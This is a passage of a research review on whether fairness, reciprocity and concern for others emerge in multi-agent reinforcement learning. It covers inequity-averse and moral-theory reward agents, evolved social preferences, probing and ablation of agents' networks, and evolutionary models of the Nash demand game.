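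In a simpler set of games, two agents sat in separate rooms and could affect each other only by pressing a button. Selfish agents never pressed it. Guilty agents pressed a button that sent their own apples to the other room, and envious agents pressed one that destroyed a richer neighbour's apples, although they gained nothing by it. Both behaviours follow from disliking inequality, but most people would hesitate to call destroying the apples fair.

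Hughes and colleagues point out that the guilty agents were easy to exploit, and that cooperation in Clean Up required most of the group to be guilty agents. This counts against the idea that such a preference would arise through competition between individuals, because a selfish agent in a guilty group would do better than its neighbours.

### Rewards based on moral theories

Inequity aversion is only one idea of morality. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built agents with rewards based on several moral theories. These agents ignored their own game payoffs except where the moral reward included them. Each pair played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 10,000 rounds, in 100 separate runs. Each player got 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and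 the cooperator got 1.

| Agent | Reward in each round | With its own kind | With a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own payoff | Both defect | Both defect |
| Utilitarian | The sum of both payoffs | Both cooperate | It is exploited |
| Rule-based | −5 for defecting on a partner that cooperated last time, otherwise 0 | Both cooperate | It is exploited |
| Kind | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | Both cooperate | It is exploited |
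| Equality-seeking | 1 minus the difference in payoffs divided by their sum | Both defect in half the runs | Both defect |

The equality-seeking agents did worst among the moral agents because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both earn the full equality reward of 1. They also exploited the other moral agents in 15 to 20 percent of runs because they had not finished learning. In much longer runs, they slowly became cooperative. An agent whose reward was an equal mix of equality and kindness behaved just like a kind agent.

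Several of these agents could follow their morality without any moral concept. The kind agent gets 5 points for one of its two actions whatever its partner does, so it could ignore its partner. The rule-based agent has to register whether its partner cooperated last time. But its reward is 0 however it treats a defector, so the rule did not require it to let selfish agents exploit it.

In a later study of mixed populations, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) put 16 agents together and let them choose their partners. Eight agents were of one type, and the other eight were each of a different type, including four designed to be antisocial, such as one rewarded for defecting. About 70 percent of agents cooperated when the majority was utilitarian or kind, but only 60 percent did when the majority was rule-based. The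 rule-based agents almost always cooperated, but they kept choosing aggressive partners that exploited them.

Populations with an equality-seeking majority cooperated less than these. But the lone selfish agent cooperated more there than in most other populations, nearly 40 percent of the time according to the researchers. With a utilitarian majority, it cooperated only about 10 percent of the time. Fairness probably had this useful effect because it resembled reciprocity, since an agent can keep payoffs equal only by matching its partner's move, much as tit-for-tat does.

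### When the agents are not equals

In all of these experiments, the agents had the same abilities and rewards. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) instead trained ten agents in a version of Harvest where five earned 0.5 points for each apple and the other five earned 1.5. Agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps.

Inequity aversion backfired because the low-reward agents fell behind whatever they did, were heavily penalised for it, and eventually stopped moving, which left the apples to the others. Demir and colleagues also tried a preference that penalises an agent when the ratio of its own rewards to the others' average departs from one. Low-reward and high-reward agents then fired equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game, which suggests that the low-reward agents were reducing inequality by aiming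 at them.

Their solution was to compare each agent with its own possibilities:

adjusted total = (e − lowest e so far) / (highest e so far − lowest e so far)

They illustrate the idea with a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If this prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, the betrayer serves five years and the partner three. Comparing the sentences directly makes the betrayer look like the victim. On the adjusted scale, the betrayer gets their best possible result and the partner gets their worst.

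Agents with the adjusted preference cooperated more, whichever type they were, and fired less. The adjustment may not be the only cause, because the researchers also set the strength of each type's preference by hand and made it stronger for high-reward agents in this game.

This result helps in designing the proposed test. Among identical agents, equal numbers of apples, equal points and equal success relative to what each could achieve are equivalent, so a probe for one will also detect the others. The three would differ among agents with unequal rewards. The adjusted preference allows one agent to earn three times as many points as another for the same harvest. Demir and colleagues decided for their agents whether that is fair, as any designer of such a reward must.

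### Judging others by one's own rewards

Inequity-averse agents normally have direct access to each other's rewards, which people don't have. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) replaces this access with something closer to imagining oneself in another's place. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions. During training, it also receives the other agents' observations and actions, and applies its model to them to estimate the reward it would have received in their position. The designers then use these estimates in a standard social preference.

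In Clean Up, five agents with inequity aversion of this kind divided both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. The most productive group consisted of benevolent agents, which observed the others' true rewards and preferred them to be high, regardless of inequality. This group harvested 1,530 apples, and the fair group harvested about 12 percent fewer. However, the benevolent group's two poorest members did 96 percent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Concern for others' welfare therefore led to a very different society from concern for equality. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) combined the two preferences and similarly concluded that altruism gets agents to contribute, while fairness makes the contributions mutual.

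The inequity-averse agents managed this in Clean Up partly because they also estimated what each agent was about to earn. Without these estimates, an agent that has just eaten an apple looks far ahead of one that has just cleaned, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. When agents compared true past rewards and strongly disliked being ahead, they stopped eating. But when each agent could see only the area around itself, it misjudged what the others would earn, and cooperation collapsed.

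Envy was also less reliable than the earlier Harvest result suggests. In Commons Harvest with seven agents, inequity-averse agents with access to true rewards ended with a combined score of −1,935, because they either almost stopped harvesting or fired penalties at each other that lowered the score.

The method resembles Soares and Yudkowsky's suggested account of empathy, in which people model others using the machinery they use to model themselves. With it, an agent can build a rough measure of another's welfare from its own experience, without reading other agents' rewards. But designers still had to tell the agents to build the measure and to care about it. The agents also judge others' welfare by their own preferences. When two of the five agents in Clean Up valued apples twice as highly as the others did, those two got about the same number of apples as everyone else.

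Designers can also use human data to set the strength of a preference. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) used happiness ratings from 40 participants to set the penalty for a risky choice that left a partner with a poor result. Their agents chose the safe option 45.9 percent of the time, compared with 48.4 percent for people. But the estimate behind the penalty is very uncertain (p = 0.44), and the researchers trained each version only once. Because the guilt came from human data, even a precise match would not be evidence of how guilt might arise without people.

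### Letting evolution choose the preference

Experiments with built-in preferences show how fairness affects a group. To learn whether fairness would arise without being built in, researchers have to let selection or learning shape the preference. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) took this approach in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, using Clean Up and Harvest.

Each agent's reward was the points it earned plus the output of a tiny neural network, which took every player's recent rewards as input. Depending on the network's weights, an agent could be benevolent, envious, spiteful or indifferent. The researchers ran two processes at different speeds:

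1. Within its lifetime, an agent learned how to act by ordinary reinforcement learning on this combined reward.
2. Over many games, an evolutionary algorithm copied the more successful reward networks and made small random changes to their weights. It measured success in points alone, so an agent could not succeed merely by being pleased with itself.

Five players from a population of 50 took part in each game. The outcome depended on who played with whom and on whose points counted.

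| Who plays together | What selection favours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random players, each with its own reward network | High individual scores | No better than selfish agents in Clean Up, moderately better in Harvest |
| Players of similar cooperativeness, each with its own reward network | High individual scores | Strong cooperation in both games |
| Random players who share one reward network | A high total score for the group | Strong cooperation in both games |

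Groups without a reward network earned about 0 points in Clean Up and 400 in Harvest, which is what a group gets if everyone eats as fast as possible. Sorting players by cooperativeness made no difference unless they also had reward networks. The two successful arrangements did about as well as the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues designed by hand.

The failure in the first row makes sense if caring agents are easy to exploit. With random partners, an agent whose preferences lead it to clean the river mostly feeds others who don't clean. It earns less than they do, and selection removes its preferences. In the other two arrangements, caring agents tend to play with each other, so their preferences can spread.

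Both of those arrangements relied heavily on the researchers, who sorted the players by measuring cooperativeness directly. They counted how often an agent cleaned or checked whether it had taken less than the average harvest, so agents had no opportunity to fake it. In the third arrangement, individual agents still learned and evolved by their own success, but the reward networks were selected by the success of the whole group. This comes close to building in the preference for group benefit that the researchers then found. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared network could represent a cultural norm that spreads when groups that follow it do well. Human norms may have spread that way, but there is no such selection among selfish agents that only meet and learn.

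Group selection produced preferences suited to each game, and these did not always include fairness. The shared network that evolved in Clean Up was simple, with one of its two internal units contributing almost nothing. The researchers interpret this as plain benevolence, meaning that agents found it rewarding when others were rewarded. The network for Harvest used both units, with large weights of opposite sign, possibly because the agents also had to prevent others from taking too much. Rewards were also distributed more equally in Harvest than in Clean Up, where a group can do well if some agents clean while others eat.

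The choice of inputs is another limitation. The reward networks received only information about how well each player was doing, so evolution only had to determine how they used that information, not whether they attended to it. This is one of several ways designers can supply social concern without rewarding it. The experiment also left out some ways individual selection could favour fairness. Wang and colleagues mention kinship and reciprocity as mechanisms still to explore, and the result may not carry over to bargaining, where an agent that demands too much can end up with nothing.

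### Reciprocity from uncertain preferences

Bowen Baker of OpenAI took another approach in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020). He didn't select preferences at all. Instead, he drew new ones at random for each episode, by mixing the agents' rewards:

r′ = T r

The list r contains the rewards from the game, and the random matrix T determines how much each agent benefits from every other agent's rewards. T changes between episodes, so an agent might gain a lot from a neighbour's success in one episode and almost nothing in the next. Each agent received only a noisy description of these relationships, and the amount of noise varied. Agents then learned individually from their mixed rewards.

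Agents trained this way learned to reciprocate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In larger groups and richer games, Baker also found that agents formed teams and showed indirect reciprocity, responding to how others had treated third parties. He had built concern for others into the rewards but had not included any rule about returning favours or punishing harm.

An agent that doesn't know whether a neighbour benefits from its success has a reason to notice whether the neighbour helps or harms it, because that is good evidence of whether the neighbour is a friend or a rival. A network that learned to use this evidence would have to keep some record of who has helped and who has harmed, which is close to the reciprocity variable that the proposed test is meant to detect.

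Baker's agents are more relevant to the test than agents with built-in inequity aversion, but less relevant than Weis and colleagues' agents, which learned to cooperate without any stake in each other's success.

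## What has been found inside the networks of interacting agents

Few researchers have looked inside agents that learned together without human data. Those who have found variables for where another party is, what it is doing and whether it is about to cause trouble. None reports a variable for fairness, reciprocity or harm. In all three main experiments, the networks represented other parties mainly when this helped the agent earn its own reward.

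### Two agents that have to act together

In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) taught similar tasks to pairs of mice and pairs of artificial agents. Each agent moved around its own half of a small grid, and each half contained a target and a water port. To earn a reward, the two agents had to reach their targets within two steps of each other and then go to the water. The targets and ports moved to random places after every success, so the agents could not rely on a fixed rhythm.

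Each agent had its own network of 256 recurrent units, which carry activity over from one step to the next. The network received the positions of both agents and both targets, and produced a choice of action and a value estimate. The agents learned by trial and error in two phases, each about 16 million steps long:

1. In the non-cooperative phase, each agent learned to visit its target and then drink, whatever the other did. Its reward was 4 × (completed trials) − 0.1 × (steps).
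2. In the cooperative phase, only coordinated visits counted. The reward was 4 × (correct trials) − 0.5 × (misses) − 0.1 × (steps), where a miss means that one agent reached its target without the other doing so in time.

Neither agent can gain at the other's expense in this task, so it is not a social dilemma and gives the agents no chance to cheat or return a favour. It does require each agent to pay attention to its partner, and the ten trained pairs did. An agent that was ahead would pause or step back until its partner caught up. When Jiang and colleagues removed the partner's position from the input, correct trials fell sharply. The same change made no difference to agents that had completed only the non-cooperative phase.

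To find out what the networks represented, the researchers measured how much of the units' activity they could explain from the two agents' positions. Coordinated agents tend to be at similar distances from their targets, so some activity that seems to follow the partner may only follow the agent itself. They therefore shifted the record of the partner's movements in time, which broke its connection with the activity, and calculated

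unique partner variance = variance explained by both positions − variance explained after the shift.

This quantity was higher after the cooperative phase than after the non-cooperative one, while the equivalent quantity for the agent's own position was lower. Agents received their partner's position in both phases, so the input alone can't explain the rise. The cooperative agents had also trained for longer, but it's hard to see why that alone would have shifted activity from the agent's own position to its partner's.

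Jiang and colleagues also identified two kinds of unit that became more common with cooperative training. "Hold" units were active when the agent was close to its target and its partner was still far away. "Proceed" units were active when both were approaching their targets. The researchers then set some of these units to zero and let the agents continue:

| Units removed | Visits to the target | Correct trials | Misses |
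|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Fell by 73 percent | Fell | Did not rise |
| Hold | Little change | Fell | Rose |
| Random | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Agents without hold units went ahead when they should have waited, and agents without proceed units mostly failed to go at all. Removing random units had little effect, even in numbers large enough to match the lost activity. This meets one requirement of the proposed test, since the agents' behaviour depends on variables that nobody designed.

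A hold unit also responds to a difference between the agent and its partner, as a variable for unequal shares would have to. Small networks can evidently learn such comparisons when their reward depends on them. But these units compare distances, and the comparison indicates whether going ahead now would earn or lose the agent points.

After non-cooperative training, an agent's value estimate did not change when its partner reached the target. After cooperative training it rose, but only if the agent was one or two steps from its own target. From three steps or more, the estimate was no different from that of a non-cooperative agent. At that distance the agent could not arrive within the two-step window, so its partner's move could not help it get a reward. The estimate was tracking the agent's own expected reward.

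This is expected, because a value estimate covers only the agent's own reward. It would not include the partner's gains even if the network represented them elsewhere. To find such a representation, researchers would have to examine the 256 units themselves. But they could not have identified one in this experiment, because the two agents succeed and fail together, so any activity that tracked the partner's success would also track the agent's own.

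### The same problem in mice

In the animal version, two mice on either side of a transparent divider had to poke their noses into ports at nearly the same time to get water. The researchers gradually shortened the time allowed from 3 seconds to 0.75. About three quarters of the pairs came to coordinate better than chance, and the mice learned to wait for each other.

Jiang and colleagues recorded 12,798 neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex of mice, a brain region involved in social decisions. Some neurons tracked the mouse's own position and others its partner's. When an opaque divider blocked the view, the proportion that tracked the partner fell by 76 percent, while the proportion that tracked the mouse's own position fell by 23 percent. The activity also represented the partner more strongly just before a coordinated poke than while the mice were drinking, when they had no need to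 coordinate. The researchers could tell from the activity before a poke whether a mouse was holding back or proceeding.

Silencing the region for one second before a poke made coordination fail more often, but silencing it afterwards did not. This intervention was less specific than the experiment on the artificial agents because it affected neurons throughout the region. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether the particular neurons for holding and proceeding cause the behaviour in mice.

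The resemblance is still some evidence that very different learners form the same variables. A mouse brain and a network of 256 units have little in common, and no human concepts went into either. Jiang and colleagues go further and suggest that these principles are requirements for "any intelligent system engaged in real-time cooperation", but two systems are limited evidence for such a general claim.

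Both mice and agents coordinated much worse when they couldn't perceive their partner, so any learner that succeeds at the task probably has to represent the partner's position in some form. This supports a premise of the argument from cooperation, that agents learn to track whatever a joint problem requires. It doesn't help decide whether a concept like fairness is natural or only convergent, because the mice and the agents faced much the same problem and rewards.

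*Learning to work with others*, a related dissertation from the University of California, Los Angeles, describes agents that processed what they saw through two attention heads, parts of a network that select which information to use. The designer took the idea of two heads from the brain's separate processing of self and partner, but did not assign their roles. During training, one head came to specialise in the partner and the other in the rest of the environment. These agents coped better with new social situations than agents with a single head. Separating social from non-social information in this way might be a first step towards moral concepts, but predators also need to do it.

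### A chaser and an explorer

An earlier study by an overlapping group at UCLA shows that such representations have little to do with cooperation. Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, trained ten pairs of agents with opposed aims. An explorer tried to reach new squares of a grid, and a chaser tried to block the explorer by colliding with it. Each agent had its own 256-unit network and could see only the area around it.

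Zhang and colleagues looked for patterns of activity that rose and fell together in the two networks. If h₁(t) and h₂(t) are the lists of activity values in the two networks at time t, the method chooses weights w₁ and w₂ that maximise

covariance of w₁ · h₁(t) and w₂ · h₂(t).

It then looks for further pairs of patterns at right angles to those already found. To check that a match was not a coincidence, the researchers repeatedly shifted one record in time and recalculated. They called pairs of patterns *shared dimensions* if they matched clearly better than the shifted versions did.

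The chaser and explorer developed several shared dimensions, although the chaser gained from the collisions that the explorer was trying to avoid. As a control, Zhang and colleagues trained agents that earned nothing from collisions and could not see each other. These agents explored more squares, collided no more often than untrained ones, and had far fewer shared dimensions. When such agents could see each other, the number remained close to zero. Seeing another agent was therefore not enough to produce them unless an agent's reward also depended on what the other did.

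The researchers also trained probes to detect the other agent's behaviour. These could detect collisions, approaches and escapes from the networks of the agents that interacted, but not from those of the control agents. This comparison is weaker, because the control agents' standard input did not include the other agent's position.

To test whether the shared dimensions affected behaviour, Zhang and colleagues removed the ten strongest from the chaser's activity before it chose each action. The chaser then collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less of the time and stayed further away. Removing a similar amount of other activity had no significant effect.

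The chaser represented its opponent more strongly than the explorer did, and the chasers with the strongest representations achieved the most collisions. Similarly, mice that did more of the chasing had stronger representations of the other mouse, and pairs that spent more time attacking shared more of their activity in one class of neurons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fighting requires close attention. Strongly representing another individual, or sharing neural activity with it, is therefore not a sign of concern for its welfare.

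### An agent that anticipates a simulated human's anger

An older experiment comes closer to a morally interesting variable, whether another party is satisfied. Wichers (2020), in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, put one learning agent in a small world with a simulated human, so the agent learned nothing from real people. The agent earned rewards by pressing a button to collect apples. If it took too many, the human became angry and began taking apples away. The agent could scare the human off with an electric fence, but running the fence reduced its reward at every step. The best policy was to switch the fence on only when the human was about to become angry.

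Wichers then trained probes, each on only 50 labelled examples, to predict whether the human's preferences were satisfied, meaning that the human was neither angry nor frightened off by the fence. One probe received the activity in the last hidden layer of the agent's network, and another received the image the agent saw.

He measured their success by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple interpretation:

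AUC = the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random satisfied case than to a random unsatisfied one.

Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. The probe on the agent's network scored 0.93, so it would put about 7 in every 100 pairs in the wrong order. The probe on the image scored 0.80, so it would get about 20 wrong. The best single unit in the network scored 0.88. The image probe probably did worse because 50 examples were too few to teach it what to look for, while the agent's network had already learned this over much longer training. The lower score doesn't mean that the image lacked the information.

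In a control version, the agent lost nothing when the human took apples. There, the probe on the agent's network reached only 0.79, compared with 0.78 for a probe on the image. So the network was useful for reading the human's state only when that state threatened the agent's rewards. The agent used what it learned to decide when to turn on an electric fence.

The probe may have found a variable for "time to protect my apples" rather than one for the human's satisfaction. In this world, an angry human means that the agent is about to lose apples, so the two variables would give nearly the same readings. Wichers did not remove or alter the variable to test whether the agent relied on it, although the agent must have used some cue of this kind to time the fence well.

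The result may also be hard to reproduce in richer settings. Wichers and several collaborators later tried the idea in VizDoom, a first-person game environment, and got negative results. A member of that team agreed with a reader's suggestion that the method works only in a middle range of difficulty. If the human's preference is too obvious from the environment, the agent's network adds nothing, and if it's too subtle, the agent doesn't learn it.

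### How a probe can find the wrong variable

The prisoner's dilemma set out earlier makes the problem of interpretation exact. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether an agent represents its partner's payoff, and trains a probe to predict that payoff from the agent's activity. The possible outcomes are:

| Outcome | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
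| Only the partner defects | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the agent defects | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Trained agents often settle into steady cooperation or steady defection. If the recordings contain only those two outcomes, the two agents' payoffs are always equal and their correlation is exactly 1. A probe for the partner's payoff is then also a probe for the agent's own payoff, and more recordings of the same outcomes won't distinguish the two. Inequality between the payoffs is always 0, so a probe can't be trained to detect it.

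Now suppose the recordings contain all four outcomes equally often. Each player's average payoff is 2.25. Subtracting this from each payoff, multiplying the two players' results for each outcome and adding them up gives −10.25. The squared differences for either player add up to 14.75. The correlation is therefore

−10.25 / 14.75 ≈ −0.69.

The experimenter can now tell the two payoffs apart. Squaring the correlation gives 0.48, so a linear probe with access only to the agent's own payoff could explain about 48 percent of the variation in the partner's. If a linear probe of the network explains much more than that on new examples, the network must contain information about the partner's payoff beyond what the agent's own payoff provides.

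This works only for simple probes. Each of the agent's four possible payoffs occurs with just one payoff for the partner, so a more flexible probe could memorize the pairs (3 with 3, 0 with 5, and so on) and predict the partner's payoff perfectly from a network that represented only the agent's own. One solution is to vary the payoffs between games, so that when the agent gets 3, its partner sometimes gets 1 and sometimes 5.

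Varying the payoffs also helps test whether a network represents inequality. In the standard table, payoffs are unequal exactly when the two players make different moves. A probe that seems to detect unfairness may therefore be detecting only the difference in moves, even if the recordings include every outcome. To distinguish the two, the experimenter would need games in which two cooperators receive different amounts, or in which a cooperator and a defector receive the same amount.

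Getting all four outcomes is also difficult. An experimenter can force agents to make moves they would not choose, but the agents' networks may behave oddly in situations they have rarely encountered. Training and testing the agents with a variety of partners would be better, because unequal outcomes would then arise naturally.

### From readable to used

Even when a probe finds the right variable, the agent may not use it. Researchers therefore have to change the variable and watch what the agent does. If v is its direction in the network's activity h, scaled to length 1, they can do this in several ways:

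- *Ablation* removes the variable. The new activity is h − (v · h)v.
- *Steering* increases or decreases it. The new activity is h + cv, where c sets the strength and direction of the push.
- *Patching* replaces it with a value recorded in another situation. For example, an experimenter could record an agent's activity while it plays a cheat and insert the relevant part while it plays a reliable partner.

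If ablation makes an agent stop cooperating, its cooperation depended on something in the removed activity. If steering the agent towards "this partner is a cheat" makes it withhold cooperation, that variable can also cause the behaviour. Patching has the advantage of using activity that the network actually produces, whereas strong steering may put the network in a state it never reaches by itself.

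The confusion between an agent's own interests and its partner's can also affect these experiments. Suppose v is the direction for the partner's payoff and u, also of length 1, is the direction for the agent's own. If they overlap, removing v will damage both variables. The experimenter can instead remove only the part of v at right angles to u,

v′ = v − (v · u)u, scaled to length 1.

If the agent's treatment of its partner still changes, its immediate payoff can't be the whole explanation. The agent might be responding to later gains, such as those from staying on good terms with its partner, so the experimenter should do the same for the direction of the value estimate.

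Interaction also makes ablations harder to interpret, because changing one agent soon changes what its partner does. If an ablated agent cooperates less, the cause may be the missing variable or the partner's reaction to an early mistake. Replaying the same sequence of partner moves before and after the ablation would rule out the second explanation.

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods for examining trained agents and call such work on multi-agent systems "anecdotal" so far. They warn that these methods can produce convincing but false explanations, that researchers lack reliable ways to evaluate them, and that causal effects are hard to separate.

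Researchers have steered a single agent towards different goals, and Poupart and colleagues suggest using the same technique to make agents more cooperative. They also propose running probes throughout training, as others have done with AlphaZero, to see when abilities appear and disappear. For moral concepts, such probes could show whether a variable for a partner's record appeared before stable cooperation and so could have helped produce it. If the variable appeared much later, the agents must have learned to cooperate without it.

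An alternative is to build agents whose concepts are easier to read from the start. In *Escaping Local Views*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed agents that compress their observations and history into a small set of concept slots. The agents estimate the value of their actions using only these slots, which makes it easier to see what a decision depends on. Training determines what each slot represents.

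This design would only partly suit the proposed test. The designers decide that there will be separate concepts and how many, and they add training goals that make the slots describe the agent's observations and, when combined, the state of the whole environment. A slot might therefore encode how much each agent has because this improves the description, even if no agent needs that information. Sun and colleagues also tested the method on teams with one shared reward, where no member has a reason to cheat another.

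### Agents in social dilemmas

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that probed the networks of agents trained in a social dilemma for representations of a partner's payoff, a record of past favours or anything similar. Such a study may exist, but recent research on these dilemmas is mostly about producing cooperation. Morri and colleagues, for example, give each agent a model of its opponent for that purpose.

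The closest result comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found shared dimensions in all three of the additional environments they examined. One was Coins, a game in which taking a coin of the partner's colour makes the partner lose 2 points. However, this analysis tests whether activity in the two networks varies together, not whether either network represents the other player's loss.

The game Coins would be well suited to studying that question. Taking a coin earns the agent 1 point whatever its colour, so a variable for the partner's loss can't just be a variable for the agent's immediate reward. But the agents can see the colours, so a probe could tell harmless coins from harmful ones even in an untrained network. A better experiment would compare agents trained with partners that retaliate to agents trained with partners that never do. If only the agents with retaliating partners act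 on the partner's losses, then those losses matter to them as a sign of coming retaliation. If the others act on them too, self-interest is a less likely explanation, provided the designers haven't built concern for the partner into the reward.

The agents that Weis and colleagues trained in the repeated prisoner's dilemma would be even better subjects, because many of their training partners were simple players whose strategies the experimenters knew exactly. From the four probabilities that define how such a player responds to the previous round, one can calculate two quantities:

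- generosity: the average of all four probabilities
- responsiveness: the average probability after the agent cooperated, minus the average probability after it defected

If the probabilities are drawn independently at random from the same range, responsiveness and generosity are uncorrelated across players. A linear probe for responsiveness, which is close to what people mean by reciprocity, then could not succeed just by detecting generosity.

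The experimenter could also test whether a variable represents the partner's reciprocity or the agent's own expected payoff. In the repeated game, an agent earns more by exploiting a partner that always cooperates than by cooperating with one that copies its last move. A variable for expected payoff should be higher with the unconditional cooperator, while a variable for reciprocity should be higher with the copier. If the experimenter found a reciprocity variable, patching could show whether the agent uses it. If it does, an agent that was exploiting an unconditional cooperator should begin to cooperate when its activity is replaced with activity recorded with a copier.

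## Whether bargaining populations settle on equal division

If Curry and colleagues are right, a concept of fairness should form where agents of equal standing repeatedly bargain over things they can divide. Before searching for that concept inside a network, it helps to know whether such agents would divide things equally. Philosophers and economists have studied this question since the 1990s with evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of how strategies spread through a population. Equal division is the most likely outcome in many of their models, but its likelihood depends on who meets whom, and visible differences between groups can prevent it.

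### The demand game

In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), the philosopher Brian Skyrms starts with two people who have to divide a chocolate cake to which neither has any special claim. He models this with a game devised by the mathematician John Nash. In a version with ten units, each player claims some number of units without knowing the other's claim. Both players get what they claimed if the claims add up to ten or less, and otherwise both get nothing.

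Claims of 5 and 5 are stable because a player who asks for more gets nothing and one who asks for less gets less. Every other pair of claims that adds up to ten, such as 9 and 1, is stable for the same reason. Assuming that the players are rational therefore doesn't explain why people who play this game in the laboratory split equally.

Evolutionary models replace the two rational players with a large population whose members each have a fixed claim and meet at random. Under the *replicator dynamics*, claims that earn more than the population's average become more common:

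new share = old share × (average payoff of the claim / average payoff of the population)

The equation began as a model of reproduction, but it also describes people who copy whoever is doing well. In *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, Skyrms adds that others have derived the equation as a limiting case of reinforcement learning. Results about it are therefore relevant to agents that learn from rewards, though a deep network may behave quite differently from the simple learners in that derivation.

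Suppose the only possible claims are 4, 5 and 6, and write x₄, x₅ and x₆ for their shares of the population. On average, the three claims earn

- 4 for a claim of 4, which is compatible with all the others
- 5 × (1 − x₆) for a claim of 5, which fails only against a 6
- 6 × x₄ for a claim of 6, which succeeds only against a 4.

If each claim starts with a third of the population, the 4s earn 4, the 5s earn 3.33 and the 6s earn 2. The 4s do best at first, but the 6s quickly become rarer, so the 5s fail less often. The 5s earn 3.93 in the next generation. In the one after that they earn 4.25, which is more than the 4s earn, and from there they take over.

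Now suppose that two thirds of the population claim 4 and one third claim 6. The 4s earn 4, and the 6s earn 6 × 2/3, which is also 4. If the 6s became more common, they would meet fewer 4s and earn less, so their share would shrink again. A newcomer who claims 5 earns only 5 × 2/3, or 3.33, and dies out. The mix is stable, although everyone would earn 5 if all claimed 5. Players waste part of the resource whenever two 4s meet and all of it whenever two 6s meet.

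### Starting points that lead to equality

Because both outcomes are stable, the result depends on where the population starts. In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) estimated the basins of attraction from 100,000 random starting populations in which individuals could claim any whole number of units from 0 to 10.

| Final state | Populations |
|---|---|
| Everyone claims 5 | 62,209 |
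| A mix of 4s and 6s | 27,469 |
| A mix of 3s and 7s | 8,801 |
| A mix of 2s and 8s | 1,483 |
| A mix of 1s and 9s | 38 |

Between 57 and 63 percent of starting points led to equal division when the units were larger or smaller. Very unequal mixes are rare, but more than a third of populations fail to reach equality. The estimate treats every starting population as equally likely, and nobody knows whether that is true of real populations.

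Occasional mistakes can move a population out of an unequal mix. If players sometimes try a random claim, enough of them will eventually claim 5 at the same time to tip the population into equal division. Mistakes can also tip it back, but this takes far longer. The economist Peyton Young proved in 1993 that as mistakes become rarer, the share of time the population spends at equal division approaches 100%. He calls such a state *stochastically stable*.

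However, equal division may take an extremely long time to emerge. In the example with claims of 4, 5 and 6, the tipping point occurs when 2/3 of the population claim 4, 2/15 claim 5 and 1/5 claim 6, since all three claims then earn exactly 4. To reach it from the stable mix, 2/15 of the population would have to switch from 6 to 5. Alexander and Skyrms point out that in a population of 10,000, this means 1,334 players making the same experiment at once. Equal division may therefore never occur in a training run of realistic length, even though it is certain in the limit.

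### Players who meet their own kind

Skyrms explains equal division by relaxing the assumption that players meet at random. Suppose players have an extra chance r of meeting their own type. A type with share x of the population then meets itself with probability x + r(1 − x) and meets every other type correspondingly less often.

This hurts the 6s, because they get nothing from each other. In the mix of 4s and 6s, the share of 4s has to rise until the 6s again meet a 4 two thirds of the time. A rare newcomer who claims 5 then meets a 4 equally often, and also meets another 5 with probability r. The newcomer therefore earns

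5 × (r + 2/3),

which is more than 4 when r is above 2/15, or about 0.13. Above that level, the mix is no longer stable and newcomers can invade.

Skyrms used claims of one third, one half and two thirds of a cake, for which the same calculation gives a threshold of 1/6. He set r at 1/5 and proved that every population containing all three types then moves to equal division. The proof holds for any process in which claims spread when they earn more than average and decline when they earn less, not just for the replicator equation. He described the result as perhaps the beginning of an explanation of our concept of justice, and later stressed that he meant the claim to be modest.

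D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, asked why players should be expected to meet others who use the same strategy. Relatives may cluster if claims are inherited, but Skyrms wanted his explanation to cover learning and culture as well as genes. If players choose their partners, those who claim half benefit from finding each other, while greedy players benefit from avoiding each other because two of them get nothing. Modest players have no reason to be selective, since they get what they claim whoever they meet.

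They simulated these cases in finite populations, using Skyrms's three claims:

1. When only the fair players sought each other out, with a correlation of 0.2, the trap that Skyrms had removed came back. Some starting points again led to a mix of greedy and modest players.
2. When greedy players also avoided each other to the same degree, the basin of attraction of this mix grew by about 67 percent.
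3. When both had to pay a cost for searching, it grew by about another 13 percent. Modest players don't search, so they saved the cost.

Skyrms accepts that the pattern of correlation determines the outcome. His own model's result holds under small changes to that pattern, but not large ones. He suspected that the greedy–modest mix would become unstable again if players were better at finding and avoiding each other. D'Arms and colleagues had reported the opposite, that the greedy–modest trap grew even when both abilities increased together. Their evidence is stronger on this point because Skyrms presented no simulation of it.

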